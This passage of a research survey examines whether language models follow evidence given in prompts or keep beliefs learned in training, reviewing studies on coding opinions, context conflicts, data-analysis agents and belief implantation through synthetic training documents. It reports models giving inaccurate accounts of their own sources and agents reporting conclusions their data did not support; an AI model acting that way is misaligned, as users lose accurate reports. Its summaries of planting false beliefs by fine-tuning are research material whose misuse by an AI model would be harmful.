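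Brown and Cusati count only a yes as correct. That is harsh on the question of typing, where a noncommittal answer may be better. All five assistants also agreed that the factors affecting code quality vary from project to project, which is a reason to hesitate before saying yes about typing in general.

This is weak evidence against the idea that models express many firm opinions about language design. But a model that answers general questions about typing cautiously could still attribute a particular result to it. Someone who pastes in a table and asks why the Java version had fewer bugs implies that there is a reason to find, and static typing is an obvious one to offer.

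Of the assistants' 85 answers, 64 gave no clear evidence for their views. Blackbox AI produced 17 of the other 21 and cited 162 sources in them. Of these, 46 were blog posts, 37 came from question-and-answer sites and 31 were academic research. Four of the research references were to the paper from which Brown and Cusati had taken their claims. The few references from Claude and Gemini were mostly phrases such as "research has shown".

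When the researchers asked each assistant how it had reached its answers, Copilot credited its training data all 17 times. One of Gemini's explanations described its answer as including a reference to a relevant study, but the answer contained only a reference number with nothing attached. So a model's account of its evidence can be wrong even about the answer it just gave.

### Do programmers think the same way?

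Sixteen of the 17 claims came from Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird's 2016 survey of Microsoft engineers. Brown and Cusati added the last one, about debugging tools. Their comparison with the survey is loose because the engineers answered on a five-point scale, but the resemblance is clear.

The engineers disagreed least about the value of code reviews, coding standards, static analysis tools and asserts (checks that stop a program when an expected condition is false). All five assistants endorsed all four. Three of the claims that most divided the engineers also divided the assistants most: that code quality depends on the programming language, that fixing a bug is riskier than adding a feature, and that experience on a project matters more than general experience.

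We would expect this if the assistants had absorbed programmers' opinions from their writing. We would also expect it if some claims have better support than others, since engineers and assistants should both agree with well-supported claims. The survey and its replication can't separate these explanations, because neither tests whether people or models change their answers after seeing a new result.

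Brown and Cusati measured disagreement among the assistants by coding a yes as 1, a noncommittal answer as 2 and a no as 3, then calculating the variance of the five answers. The claim about bug fixes, with two yeses and three noes, has the highest variance, at 0.96. The claims about static typing and code reviews both have a variance of zero, although the assistants all accepted one and all declined to judge the other.

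The assistants are also long out of date, and they answered each question only once. The study is useful mainly as a record of what such systems said in early 2024.

### Familiar libraries and the pull of Python

Models also express preferences through the code they write. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The study first gave the models 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library (a package of ready-made code).

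The models relied heavily on a few popular libraries. NumPy, which does numerical calculations, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. Pandas, which handles tables of data, appeared in 58% of the tasks, while Polars, a newer library that does similar work, never appeared.

A departure from the reference solution isn't necessarily a mistake, since there are often several good ways to do a task. The main prompt also told the models to use some external library, which would encourage them to use one they didn't need. Twist and colleagues tried stricter and looser versions of this instruction and found similar preferences. Their comparison with newer libraries is less convincing as evidence of a bias, because they judged the newer ones by how fast they were gaining stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, which measures enthusiasm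 rather than whether a library suits the task.

To test how models choose a programming language, the researchers picked five projects for which they considered Python a poor fit, such as a low-latency trading platform and a library for running tasks in parallel. They asked each of eight models 100 times to write the initial code for each project. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript was the most used in 8. The models never used Rust, a language designed for speed and memory safety.

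The pattern varied by project. Seven of the eight models used Python most often for the trading platform, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose Java. Only two used Python most often for a web server that handles many requests at once, and five preferred JavaScript. Both projects need good performance, so a belief that Python is fast wouldn't by itself produce this difference. The models may have been following what programmers usually do in each field, since JavaScript is a common choice for web servers and Python is popular in finance.

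### What a choice shows about a belief

The models did not seem to think Python was the best language for these projects. When Twist and colleagues asked them to rank the best languages, the models didn't rank Python highly and sometimes left it out. A model's top-ranked language was the one it used most in only 7 of the 40 cases.

Twist and colleagues suggest that the models lack a general representation of which technology fits which requirements that they could apply both when giving advice and when writing code. That is possible, but the two requests also differ. "What is the best language for a trading platform?" is a question about the finished product, while "Write the initial code" may reasonably call for a short draft that the user can read and run straight away. Many experienced programmers would write that draft in Python too.

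A model may also choose Python because it makes fewer mistakes in that language. On Multi-LCB, where models attempted the same problems in twelve languages, their average score was highest in Python. A user may be better off with working Python than with Rust that doesn't compile, so a model could choose Python even if it correctly predicts that Rust would run faster.

More recent models still fall back on Python. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* tested five of them as coding agents on problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. In languages they were less proficient in, the agents repeatedly wrote programs that didn't compile, and they sometimes worked around the target language by prototyping in Python first. This looks more like a way of coping with limited skill than a judgement that Python is better. The agents also relied more on inputs they had invented than on the tests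 they had been given, which is closer to putting their own expectations ahead of the evidence, though a programmer may have good reason to add tests.

Some preferences may have little to do with the options' merits. Rahman, Guha and Menon (2026), in *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control*, studied three code models whose internals can be inspected. For each pair of languages or libraries, they computed the average difference in a model's internal activity between the two options. Adding that difference to the model's activity while it wrote code made it much more likely to use the chosen option, often even when the prompt asked for the other one.

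So a researcher can change which language a model uses without giving it a new reason to prefer that language. This makes it risky to infer a model's beliefs from its choices alone. It doesn't show that the model has no reasons for its ordinary choices, because the same technique might also change what the model says it believes.

A better test would be to request the same trading program twice, once with no limit on response time and once with a limit that Python can't meet. Switching to C++ or Rust under the strict limit would suggest that information about speed has some influence on the model's choice of language. If the model still uses Python after correctly predicting that it will be too slow, that prediction isn't guiding its choice.

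## When do models follow the evidence they are given, and when their prior?

Kotzbauer's benchmark tested models' priors, but not how models respond to evidence against them. Researchers in other fields have given models such evidence and found that they sometimes keep the answer they learned in training despite the evidence, and sometimes drop a correct answer because a document contradicts it. The outcome seems to depend largely on how familiar the subject is, what form the evidence takes and whether the model reasons in writing before it answers.

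### Finding the evidence and using it

*MWE-ECL* tests models on phrases like "spill the beans". One version of a document opens in a warehouse full of sacks of beans, and another opens with a team guarding the plans for a product launch. Up to about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated text follow. Both versions end with the same sentence, in which Riley spills the beans, and the model must decide whether Riley revealed a secret or dropped actual beans.

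Each model answered three questions about every case. For the first, it had to identify the scene that opened the document, to check that it could find it. For the second, it saw the document without that scene, which showed its default reading. For the third, it saw the full document and had to give the right reading. A conflict case is one where the model's default reading was wrong, so only the opening scene could correct it.

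DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly always identified the scene but had the lowest correction rate in conflict cases, at 80.6%. The rate was 91.1% for MiniMax-M3 and 100% for Qwen3.6-Plus, GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.1. Errors tended to favour the usual meaning. The eight models made 19 errors on "cold feet", and each time the model chose the figurative sense even though it had identified the literal scene when asked.

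When one prompt asked for both the scene and the reading, DeepSeek V4 Pro named the scene every time but still misread 8% to 10% of the phrases. Asking the two questions separately therefore doesn't fully explain why a model can find the scene but fail to use it.

The differences between models are harder to interpret. The researchers switched off extended reasoning for five of the eight models and left the other three on their providers' default settings. Only those three got perfect scores. They may be better at using context, or may have reasoned before answering.

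### How much evidence a belief is worth

A model can also change its answer by too little or too much. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures this with coin tosses, for which the correct change is known exactly. If we know nothing about a coin in advance and see k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is (k + 1) / (n + 2). One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so do 20 heads in 40, but a few more heads should move the first estimate much further than the second. The paper calls the current estimate the *content* of a belief. The belief's *weight* is the number of new tosses that would count as much as it does.

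They measured weight as follows:

1. They gave the model old evidence, either as a record that listed (for example) 64 outcomes in order or as a summary that stated how many were heads.
2. They asked for an estimate, such as the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses.
3. They added 16 new tosses, of which 25% or 75% were heads, and asked again.
4. They repeated this with different shares of heads in the old evidence and fitted the equation

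new estimate = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads).

Here a is how strongly the old evidence still counts, and S is how strongly the new evidence counts. After n old tosses and m new ones, the weight of the old belief is m × a / S. For an ideal reasoner, a is n / (n + m + 2) and S is m / (n + m + 2), so the weight is n. This means that 64 old tosses count as much as 64 new ones.

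The models often gave the 64 old tosses far too little or too much weight. Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, these tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when given as a record and as 9 to 151 when given as a summary. The 16 new tosses should make up 20% of the total evidence, but they make up 64% for a model that counts the old tosses as 9 and about 10% for one that counts them as 151. The largest models were no more accurate than the smallest. The weight also depended on the wording of the question. Qwen3.5-397B gave the same summary the weight of 9 tosses when asked about the next hundred tosses and 25 when asked about the next one.

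Two models, or one model on two occasions, can therefore agree on an estimate but disagree after the next result. Li and colleagues added the same 16 tosses to records and summaries that had produced nearly the same estimate. In five of six models, the estimates then changed by clearly different amounts, with the larger change 1.6 to 2.5 times the smaller.

Written reasoning removed most of the error. When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then weighted the 64 tosses as if there were between 58 and 67, whether they were given a summary or a record. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighted both forms as close to 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave a record.

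These beliefs all came from the prompt, and training gives a model no basis for a strong prior about an unnamed coin. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the strength of a model's prior that functional code is slow. It does suggest a problem for assistants that replace old benchmark results with a summary, because the summary may influence their answers much more or much less than the results did.

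### When a model gives up a correct answer

Models can also fail in the opposite way, by following a wrong document over their own correct knowledge. Pham and Tran measured this with GRACE, a set of factual questions, each paired with a small network of linked facts from Wikidata. They kept each question the same and changed only the facts, which could be right, incomplete, wrong, or a mixture of right and wrong.

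Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Llama-3.1-8B were also tested on questions that each could answer correctly without any context. Given a wrong context and permission to use its own knowledge, Qwen was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama only 12.0%.

They failed in different ways, though. Llama gave a wrong answer in only about 20% of these cases, so most of the time it gave no answer, which is a fairly sensible response to a suspicious document. Qwen followed the wrong contexts much more often. Across all of them, including those for questions it couldn't answer without a context, its rate of wrong answers was 64 percentage points higher than its rate of right ones.

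Some methods make the problem worse. The more a context changes a model's predictions, the more strongly AdaCAD pushes the model towards that context. On questions Llama could answer without any context, this raised its share of wrong answers from 20% to 70% when the context was wrong.

In Pham and Tran's remedy, the model first writes short notes on what it knows about the facts in the context, for example to confirm or contradict them. It does this six times before answering. A note that appears in all six runs is more likely to be something the model knows than a guess. A small trained network uses this consistency and other signs to give each note a confidence score. The model then states what is in the context separately from what it knows, and a second trained component, the selector, estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right.

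The user supplies the last ingredient, which is the share of contexts in this setting that are likely to be right. The selector learned from data in which one context in four was right, or odds of 1 to 3. If the user gives a different share, the system adjusts every answer that came from the context:

new odds = old odds × (user's odds that a context is right ÷ 1/3)

Suppose the selector estimates a 40% chance that an answer from the context is right, or odds of 2 to 3. If the user says that half of all contexts are right, the odds triple to 2 to 1, or 67%. If the user says one in ten, the odds fall to 2 to 9, or 18%. The system gives its best answer only if the probability is above 50%, and otherwise abstains.

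Without this setting, a system's expected score is the average of its scores on right and wrong contexts, weighted by how common each type is.

The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Pham and Tran's system scored 45.3 with Qwen and 35.0 with Llama, while the best competing methods scored 29.4 and 27.5. On questions the models could answer unaided, the system raised accuracy when the context was wrong from 8.2% to 67.0% for Qwen and from 12.0% to 32.2% for Llama. When the researchers varied the share of right contexts and told the system that share, it beat the best competitor by up to 26 points. This advantage disappeared as the share neared 100%.

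Most of this seems to come from the notes. Removing them lowered the score by 21.7 points with Qwen and 14.4 with Llama, more than the system's lead over its competitors. The remedy also works only if the model has learned the subject. On questions about housing law, where Qwen was usually wrong, the system scored 2.0 and an ordinary prompt scored 11.4. On ClashEval, an outside test in which 89% of the documents had been altered, the Llama version scored higher than most methods but lower than one that ignored the documents.

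A general level of trust would help a model less with a benchmark table, because the fact that most such tables are accurate wouldn't show that a slow TypeScript program in the energy ranking had run on a single core.

### Weak on raw numbers, strong on familiar subjects

A 2024 study suggests why a model might rely on its prior when the evidence is a table. In *On Evaluating LLMs' Capabilities as Functional Approximators*, Siddiqui, Chen and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could find a pattern in data by giving it 25 points from each of ten mathematical curves and asking for further values. A small neural network trained on the same points did better on eight of the ten curves.

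They then asked GPT-4 to predict whether people had high or low incomes, using 100 examples with 13 features each. In one version, the features were bare numbers and the prompt didn't mention income. In the other, the features had names such as education and age, and the prompt told the model to use what it knew about the subject. GPT-4 got 62.6% right with the bare numbers and 79.4% with the named features. A neural network trained on the same 100 examples got 73.9%, and one trained on 10,000 got 82.0%.

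The improvement is large, but the scores are less impressive than they look because about three quarters of the people in the original dataset have low incomes. Always answering "low" would score about 76% if the test kept that balance. The two versions differed in both the names and the instruction to use background knowledge, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

When GPT-4 saw only bare numbers, the rules it gave for its predictions relied on features such as a statistical weight that the survey had assigned to each person. When the features were named, it said that people with higher degrees and managerial jobs earn more. This is true, but GPT-4 could have said it without seeing the examples. In another task, GPT-4 had to predict carbon dioxide levels. Once it knew the subject, it said that the rise was accelerating, a pattern that Siddiqui and colleagues describe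 as not directly apparent in the data.

Here the background knowledge was correct and improved the predictions. But a model that reads numbers poorly and knows the subject well would presumably say much the same if the data showed the opposite. Siddiqui and colleagues didn't test that, so their study gives a reason to expect prior knowledge to override the data but doesn't show it happening.

Newer models may have less of this weakness. In the coin experiment, three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters were given a list of 64 tosses and made estimates for the next hundred. When the share of heads in the list changed, their estimates changed by only 2% to 32% as much. The newer Qwen3.8-27B followed the list almost completely.

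### Causes that contradict common belief

Attributions are causal claims, so tests of causal reasoning are closer to the programmer's question. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) tested models on 80 yes-or-no questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, for example by describing a fictional world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Older open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters answered between 35% and 52.5% of the questions correctly, and larger ones did no better. Yet a simple classifier could identify the right answer from the models' internal activity about 97% of the time.

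The scores don't quite support Ding and Zhang's conclusion that the spoken answers revert to common sense. On questions built so that common sense is always wrong, a model that always followed it would score zero, and one that guessed would score about 50%. Most of these results look more like guessing, perhaps with some bias towards the familiar answer. The models also had to answer immediately, without working through the evidence.

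*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested whether four models could identify the direction of the effect in 40 published findings about policies. One of the surprising findings was that parents collected their children later after a daycare centre introduced fines for lateness. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 points on findings that match common expectations, but by only 13.8 points on findings that contradict them.

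This is weaker evidence than it first appears that a prior survives reasoning. Averaged over all the prompts, the models did about as well on the surprising findings (69%) as on the obvious ones (68.2%). Only eight surprising findings used the harder question format on which these figures rest, and GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of those right. The models saw no data, so the study measures what they expected or remembered and can't show a prior overriding evidence.

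Models sometimes offer a causal account even when the evidence contains nothing to explain. *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media* (2026) tested models on drawing diagrams of cause and effect from posts about disasters. As a check, it gave them only posts with no relevant information, 677 about Hurricane Irma and 799 about Hurricane Harvey. GPT-5.5 still produced plausible diagrams, which scored 0.58 for Irma and 0.41 for Harvey on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to the reference. Grok 4.3 refused to draw one for Harvey. GPT-5.5's diagrams were partly correct because of what it had learned about hurricanes in training, since the posts could not have been the source.

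### Data analysts that find what they expect

Models increasingly work as agents that write code, run it on a dataset and report a conclusion. This should help them follow the evidence, since they can calculate an answer instead of estimating it from a page of numbers. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, tested whether such agents' answers come from the data. They used 18 questions about gene activity in individual cells and made altered copies of each dataset. In some copies they kept the evidence for the correct answer, in some they removed it, and in some they reversed it so that the data supported a different option. They used a statistic chosen in advance to confirm that each change had worked.

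Agents based on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. Zhang and Li counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if it was correct on the original data, changed or came with a warning when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed. Only 41% of the answers met all three conditions.

In one run, an agent had to choose which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The researchers had deleted the right gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent noticed that it was missing and chose it anyway because it was the only option left. That is a reasonable way to answer a multiple-choice question, but it isn't a finding from the data.

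The 41% is a harsh measure in one respect, because an agent would fail if it said that the reversed data contradicted well-established biology and kept its answer, although a good scientist might do the same. But Zhang and Li report that agents often noticed a change and still gave the original answer.

An expectation can also affect how a model analyses data. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. In the prompt, they assigned each agent a belief for or against immigration and told it to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report.

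Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite effects. For each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, their estimates of the change in welfare support differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Human research teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points on the same data. When the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship, a gap of 0.8 points remained.

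The two groups of agents got almost the same results in the first round of analysis and drifted apart as they chose what to try next, without needing to misreport anything. Two agents found nearly identical negative estimates. The one with anti-immigration views took them as evidence that immigration lowers support, while the other suspected differences between countries and adjusted for them. An agent that checks for confounders only when it dislikes the result will end up with a biased answer, even though checking is good practice. Another AI system reviewed the reports on this question and three others for major errors, and 86% passed.

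The prompt supplied these beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show how strong a belief from training would be. Other work suggests that agents often make little use of their results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that agents obtained a result and didn't use it in 68% of runs, and never revised a belief in 71%. Agents revised a belief because a test contradicted it in only 26% of runs, though not every result calls for a revision.

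*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) compared fourteen leading models and found that the most accurate ones under neutral instructions were often the most easily swayed by hints about the desired result.

### Counting the usual number

Pictures offer a cleaner test because anyone can count an animal's legs. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of images, each with one ordinary image and one that differs in a single count, such as a rabbit with four ears. People counted correctly in 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones.

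When the models made errors on altered images, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. If they had just been bad at counting, their errors should have been more spread out. Newer models still have the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the altered ones right.

These results are better than those in *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), where five models averaged 2.12% accuracy when counting the legs of birds and mammals with an extra leg. The two tests use different images and questions, so the gap in scores isn't a reliable measure of progress.

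Warning the models that some images had been altered and telling them to count only what was visible raised accuracy on altered images by just 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason first raised it by 3.8 points, so reasoning helped much less here than in the coin experiment. With coins, a model can write down the number of heads and then use it, but if it misjudges the number of legs in an image at first, further reasoning may just start from the wrong number.

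### Which conditions favour the prior?

**Familiar names (tested).** Zhang and Li repeated ten of their gene questions with the gene names hidden. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. Evidently the agents could analyse the data well enough, but something about the familiar names had stopped many of them from accepting the result. In CounterCount, replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, presumably because the model could still see the parrot. The effect seems to depend on whether the model recognises the subject. Similarly, a model might explain a benchmark table differently if the columns were labelled "Language A" and "Language B" instead of Haskell and Java, but none of these experiments tested that.

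In image tests, models gave the usual number 64% to 67% of the time when something was missing, such as a leg, but 22% to 36% of the time when there was something extra. The hurricane diagrams and the PECAM1 answer fit the same pattern, in which a model fills a gap with what is normally there.

**Long inputs (tested, with mixed results).** *Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2025) used questions that a model always answered the same way. It gave the model a passage with a different answer, surrounded by increasing amounts of irrelevant text. The longer the input, the more often models answered from memory. Llama-3.1-8B's scores on passages that agreed with its memory and passages that contradicted it differed by up to 10 points. Results for newer models vary. In MWE-ECL, DeepSeek V4 Pro chose the right reading 88.0% of the time at the longest setting and 89.1% on average,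 so length can't explain most of its errors. MiniMax-M3 dropped more, from 94.9% on average to 86.0% at the longest setting.

**Numerical evidence (partly tested).** GPT-4 and some small models read raw numbers poorly. It is a plausible guess that this makes a model fall back on its prior. The problem should matter less for agents that can run code. Zhang and Li's agents had no great trouble with numbers once the names were removed.

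**Weak evidence (conjecture).** Weak evidence should move a model less than strong evidence, but whether models then stay too close to their priors is an open question. Miao and colleagues show that opposing beliefs can survive in data that support neither. However, the gap between those beliefs was smaller there than in the real data, and they didn't vary the strength of the evidence gradually.

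**Strong consensus (conjecture).** Yanjie He also falsely told models that analysts agreed a policy had had no effect. On the surprising findings in the harder format, accuracy fell from 70% to 41.6%. But that consensus was in the prompt, so this is another case of a model relying too much on its context. None of these studies measured how widely the training text agreed on a claim and then tested whether models were harder to move from more widely accepted claims. The gene results hint that they might be, since textbook facts about genes are both familiar and widely accepted, but hiding the names removes both advantages, so the results can't separate the effect of consensus from that of familiarity.

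## Why does a belief from training survive contrary evidence?

A belief can survive contrary evidence because it was very strong to begin with, or because something keeps the evidence from changing it as much as it should. A belief could be strong because the training text repeated it often or contained many indirect hints of it. Memory could outweigh the evidence inside the network, or the evidence could arrive after the model has already written its conclusion. Later training may also have rewarded confident explanations over careful ones. Experiments support all of these possibilities, but they mostly used facts about capitals, cakes and chemistry, so applying the results to benchmark tables takes some guesswork.

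### Repetition

A language model learns by predicting the next word of its training text. When it predicts badly, training adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the actual word more likely next time. A claim that appears thousands of times causes many such adjustments in the same direction, whether or not it is true, and a rare claim causes few.

Models' predictions follow simple counts surprisingly closely. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied models with up to 12 billion parameters in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. How common a word is, how often it follows the preceding few words, and how close it is in meaning to its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words.

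That result concerns words. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, tested claims by continuing the training of four Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 subjects. They varied how much of the text gave a false answer, such as that the fastest animal is the tiger. When 10% of the text was false, the models preferred the false answers 5% to 9% of the time. When half was false, the rate was 27% to 33%, and at 90% or more it was above 55%. Even when the new text was evenly split, the models usually preferred the true answers, presumably because their original training supported them.

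*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) comes closer to a case where the model has evidence in front of it. Researchers trained models on sentences about people and institutions, varying how often an institution appeared with each person. They then gave the models two people's biographies and asked a question that only one person fitted. Both biographies mentioned the institution, so it didn't help to choose between them. Even so, the more often the institution had appeared with the wrong person in training, the more it pushed the model towards that person. This happened in all nine training runs, though the average effect was about ten times larger in Ministral than in Llama.

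Repetition can create a belief and influence how a model reads a prompt, but it is less clear whether repetition also makes a belief harder to dislodge. In Churina and colleagues' experiment, the answers that shifted most were concrete, common facts, while specialised ones stayed comparatively stable. If models learned frequent claims more firmly, we would expect the opposite. But retraining a model isn't the same as showing it evidence in a prompt. A better test would be to teach a model several invented claims, repeating some far more than others, until it stated them all with equal confidence, and then show it evidence against each. If the model gave up the heavily repeated claims as easily as the others, repetition would not explain why beliefs survive contrary evidence.

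Consistency seems to matter as well as frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution)),

which is 50% for a model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions a 59% share. When the errors all followed one false rule, the share was about 49%, so the model had no preference for the truth. (A false rule of a different design did lose some ground, with the correct solutions getting 55.6%.) Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either of the two main conditions.

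"Functional code is slow because it copies data" resembles the consistent kind of error. It gives the same answer for any functional program, whereas programmers' mistaken stories about individual programs have little in common. If large models learn in a similar way, they would filter out many of the odd anecdotes but keep the rule. That is far from certain, because Krestnikov's models were small. Further training doesn't necessarily fix the problem either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that models switch back and forth during training between tracking what is true and what sounds true.

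Published research on paradigms gives some idea of what was available for models to learn from. In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in GitHub*, Ray and colleagues (2014) analysed 729 projects and reported that functional languages were somewhat less prone to defects than procedural ones. They called the effect of language modest and found that factors such as project size mattered more.

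Berger and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the data in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*. They found that many of the changes labelled as bug fixes weren't bug fixes. Many files counted as TypeScript were translations of an application's menus and messages, which also use the .ts extension. The original study had linked 11 languages to more or fewer defects, but only four of those links remained after the reanalysis, and the effects were very small. Ray and several colleagues then published a rebuttal.

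A model's web training data could include both the claim that functional languages have fewer bugs and its correction, along with many short summaries. The claim is easier to repeat than the correction, which involves file extensions and statistical methods. If the summaries outnumber the corrections, repetition will favour the claim even though it has weaker support.

Repetition explains well why a model uses the paradigm as an explanation at all, since programmers have argued about paradigms for decades. It explains the mistake in the programmer's chat less well, because programmers also often write that functional code is easy to run in parallel and therefore fast. A model that had learned both claims could have picked the one that fitted the table.

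### Beliefs learned from hints

A model may also learn a belief that its training text rarely states. If many passages make more sense assuming someone holds a certain view, learning that view helps the model predict all of them. It can then apply the view to subjects the passages never mentioned.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with beliefs about oneself in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They had GPT-4o write about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believes they are incapable. They did the same for five other beliefs, including the opposite. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions.

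Researchers trained ten models on one belief at a time and gave them a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each question described a situation and offered six replies, one for each belief. Before training, the models chose a given belief's reply 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief's reply 31% to 41% of the time, even on kinds of questions that the training hadn't covered.

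One of those kinds was about why an event had happened, and there the trained belief gained 10 to 24 percentage points, so training on immediate reactions had changed how the models explained events. The training also changed their behaviour on unrelated tasks. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were about three to six times as likely as models trained on the opposite reactions to answer "I don't know" to factual questions that both could answer.

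The experiment is a weak test of whether such beliefs survive contrary evidence. Some questions in the questionnaire asked how the speaker would respond to evidence against the belief, and the answers moved towards the trained belief by 8 to 19 points. But Wu and colleagues left these questions out of their main analysis because some training prompts resembled them.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested resistance more directly in *Believe It or Not*. They had a model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, from an imaginary world in which a false claim is true. In one such world, bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the documents. The new belief usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and Llama used it even when not asked about it, such as when writing code for a smart oven.

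The results suggest that models do little to discount bad sources. Attributing the claims to well-known people and institutions made no difference, and labeling every document as false made little difference unless the claim was absurd. The variety of the documents had a larger effect. With the number of documents held fixed, a wider range barely changed the model's direct answers but made it much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere.

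Most of these beliefs also survived four turns of argument in which a second model pointed out contradictions. Telling the first model that it had just been trained on something false had little effect. But its belief fell substantially when it ran a web search that returned a detailed document contradicting the claim. Documents that supported the false claim similarly swayed models without the implanted belief.

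A benchmark table is a weaker challenge than that document, which stated what was true. The table gives only running times, and the model has to infer that they count against its explanation.

A model can also state a belief without acting on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false answers about capitals and then had them play a game that depended on those answers. When asked directly, the models gave the false answer 95.8% to 100% of the time. In the game, they made the choice that followed from it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true answers. Some false answers also influenced the game even though the model answered the direct question correctly. Asking a model about functional code is therefore an imperfect way to find out which beliefs it will use to explain a table of measurements.

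Programmers' writing is full of jokes about Java's long class names, admiration for Haskell, and complaints about slow builds. A model might form a general opinion of a paradigm from such remarks and then use it to explain a benchmark. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model on hostile reactions to functional code that never mention speed, and another on neutral comments about the same code. If both copies explained new benchmark tables the same way, indirect hints would probably not be the source of the problem.

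### Recall and reading inside the network

The models discussed here process text in layers, each with components called attention heads that carry information from earlier words to the current position. Some heads may push the output towards an answer learned in training, and others towards an answer in the prompt. If the first group has the stronger effect, the model will give the answer from training even if the prompt contradicts it.

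In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) tested prompts that contradicted what a model had learned about capital cities. A prompt would state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. Some attention heads favoured the remembered answer, Warsaw, and others favoured the one in the prompt. By turning the output of a single head up or down, the researchers could make the model give the prompt's answer up to 88% of the time. How often the country and the city had appeared in training also strongly affected which answer the model gave.

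This is good evidence that recall and reading compete, at least in GPT-2 and Pythia, which are small, old models, because changing one component changed the outcome. Merely finding information inside a network is weaker evidence. Ding and Zhang could read the right answers to their causal questions from the internal activity of models that often answered wrongly, but that doesn't show that the models could use the information.

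Churina and colleagues also ran the same question through the original model and the one they had trained on false answers. At one layer, they replaced the second model's internal state with the first's and let the rest of the network continue. This restored the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases and worked best in the late layers. The later parts of the retrained network could evidently still produce the true answer when given the original model's internal state. However, the prompts contained no contrary evidence, so the result concerns a conflict between earlier and later training, not between training and text in the prompt.

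In the capitals experiment, the prompt included a one-word alternative to the answer the model had learned. A benchmark table usually doesn't include an alternative explanation. It might show that the functional program took 2.0 seconds and the other took 1.2, but not that the library caused the difference. The model can immediately recall a link between functional style and speed, but it has to work out other causes from the code or the test conditions. It may therefore choose the familiar cause because no other is stated.

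Researchers could test this idea by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the slow program used a slower library. If the model still attributed the slowness to the paradigm, they could strengthen the attention heads that copy from the prompt. If the explanation then changed, that would suggest that information in the prompt had been competing with what the model learned in training. If it didn't change, or if the model's internal activity showed no trace of the library, the cause would probably be something else, perhaps how the model processed the prompt.

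Competition is a better explanation when the table plainly contradicts the answer, as in the programmer's chat. The prompt there did contain a competing claim, that the functional program was faster.

### Commitment to an early answer

A model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written so far influences the next token. Once an answer contains "the functional program was slower because", the most likely continuation is a reason why functional programs are slow. People rarely stop halfway through an explanation to say that its premise is false, so the writing that models are trained on contains few examples of this.

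Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for this pattern by first measuring how likely a model was to give each answer without reasoning. They found that these probabilities were related both to the reasoning the model wrote and to how it used that reasoning to reach an answer. This correlation isn't necessarily a fault, because a model whose initial answer is right should also write reasoning that supports it.

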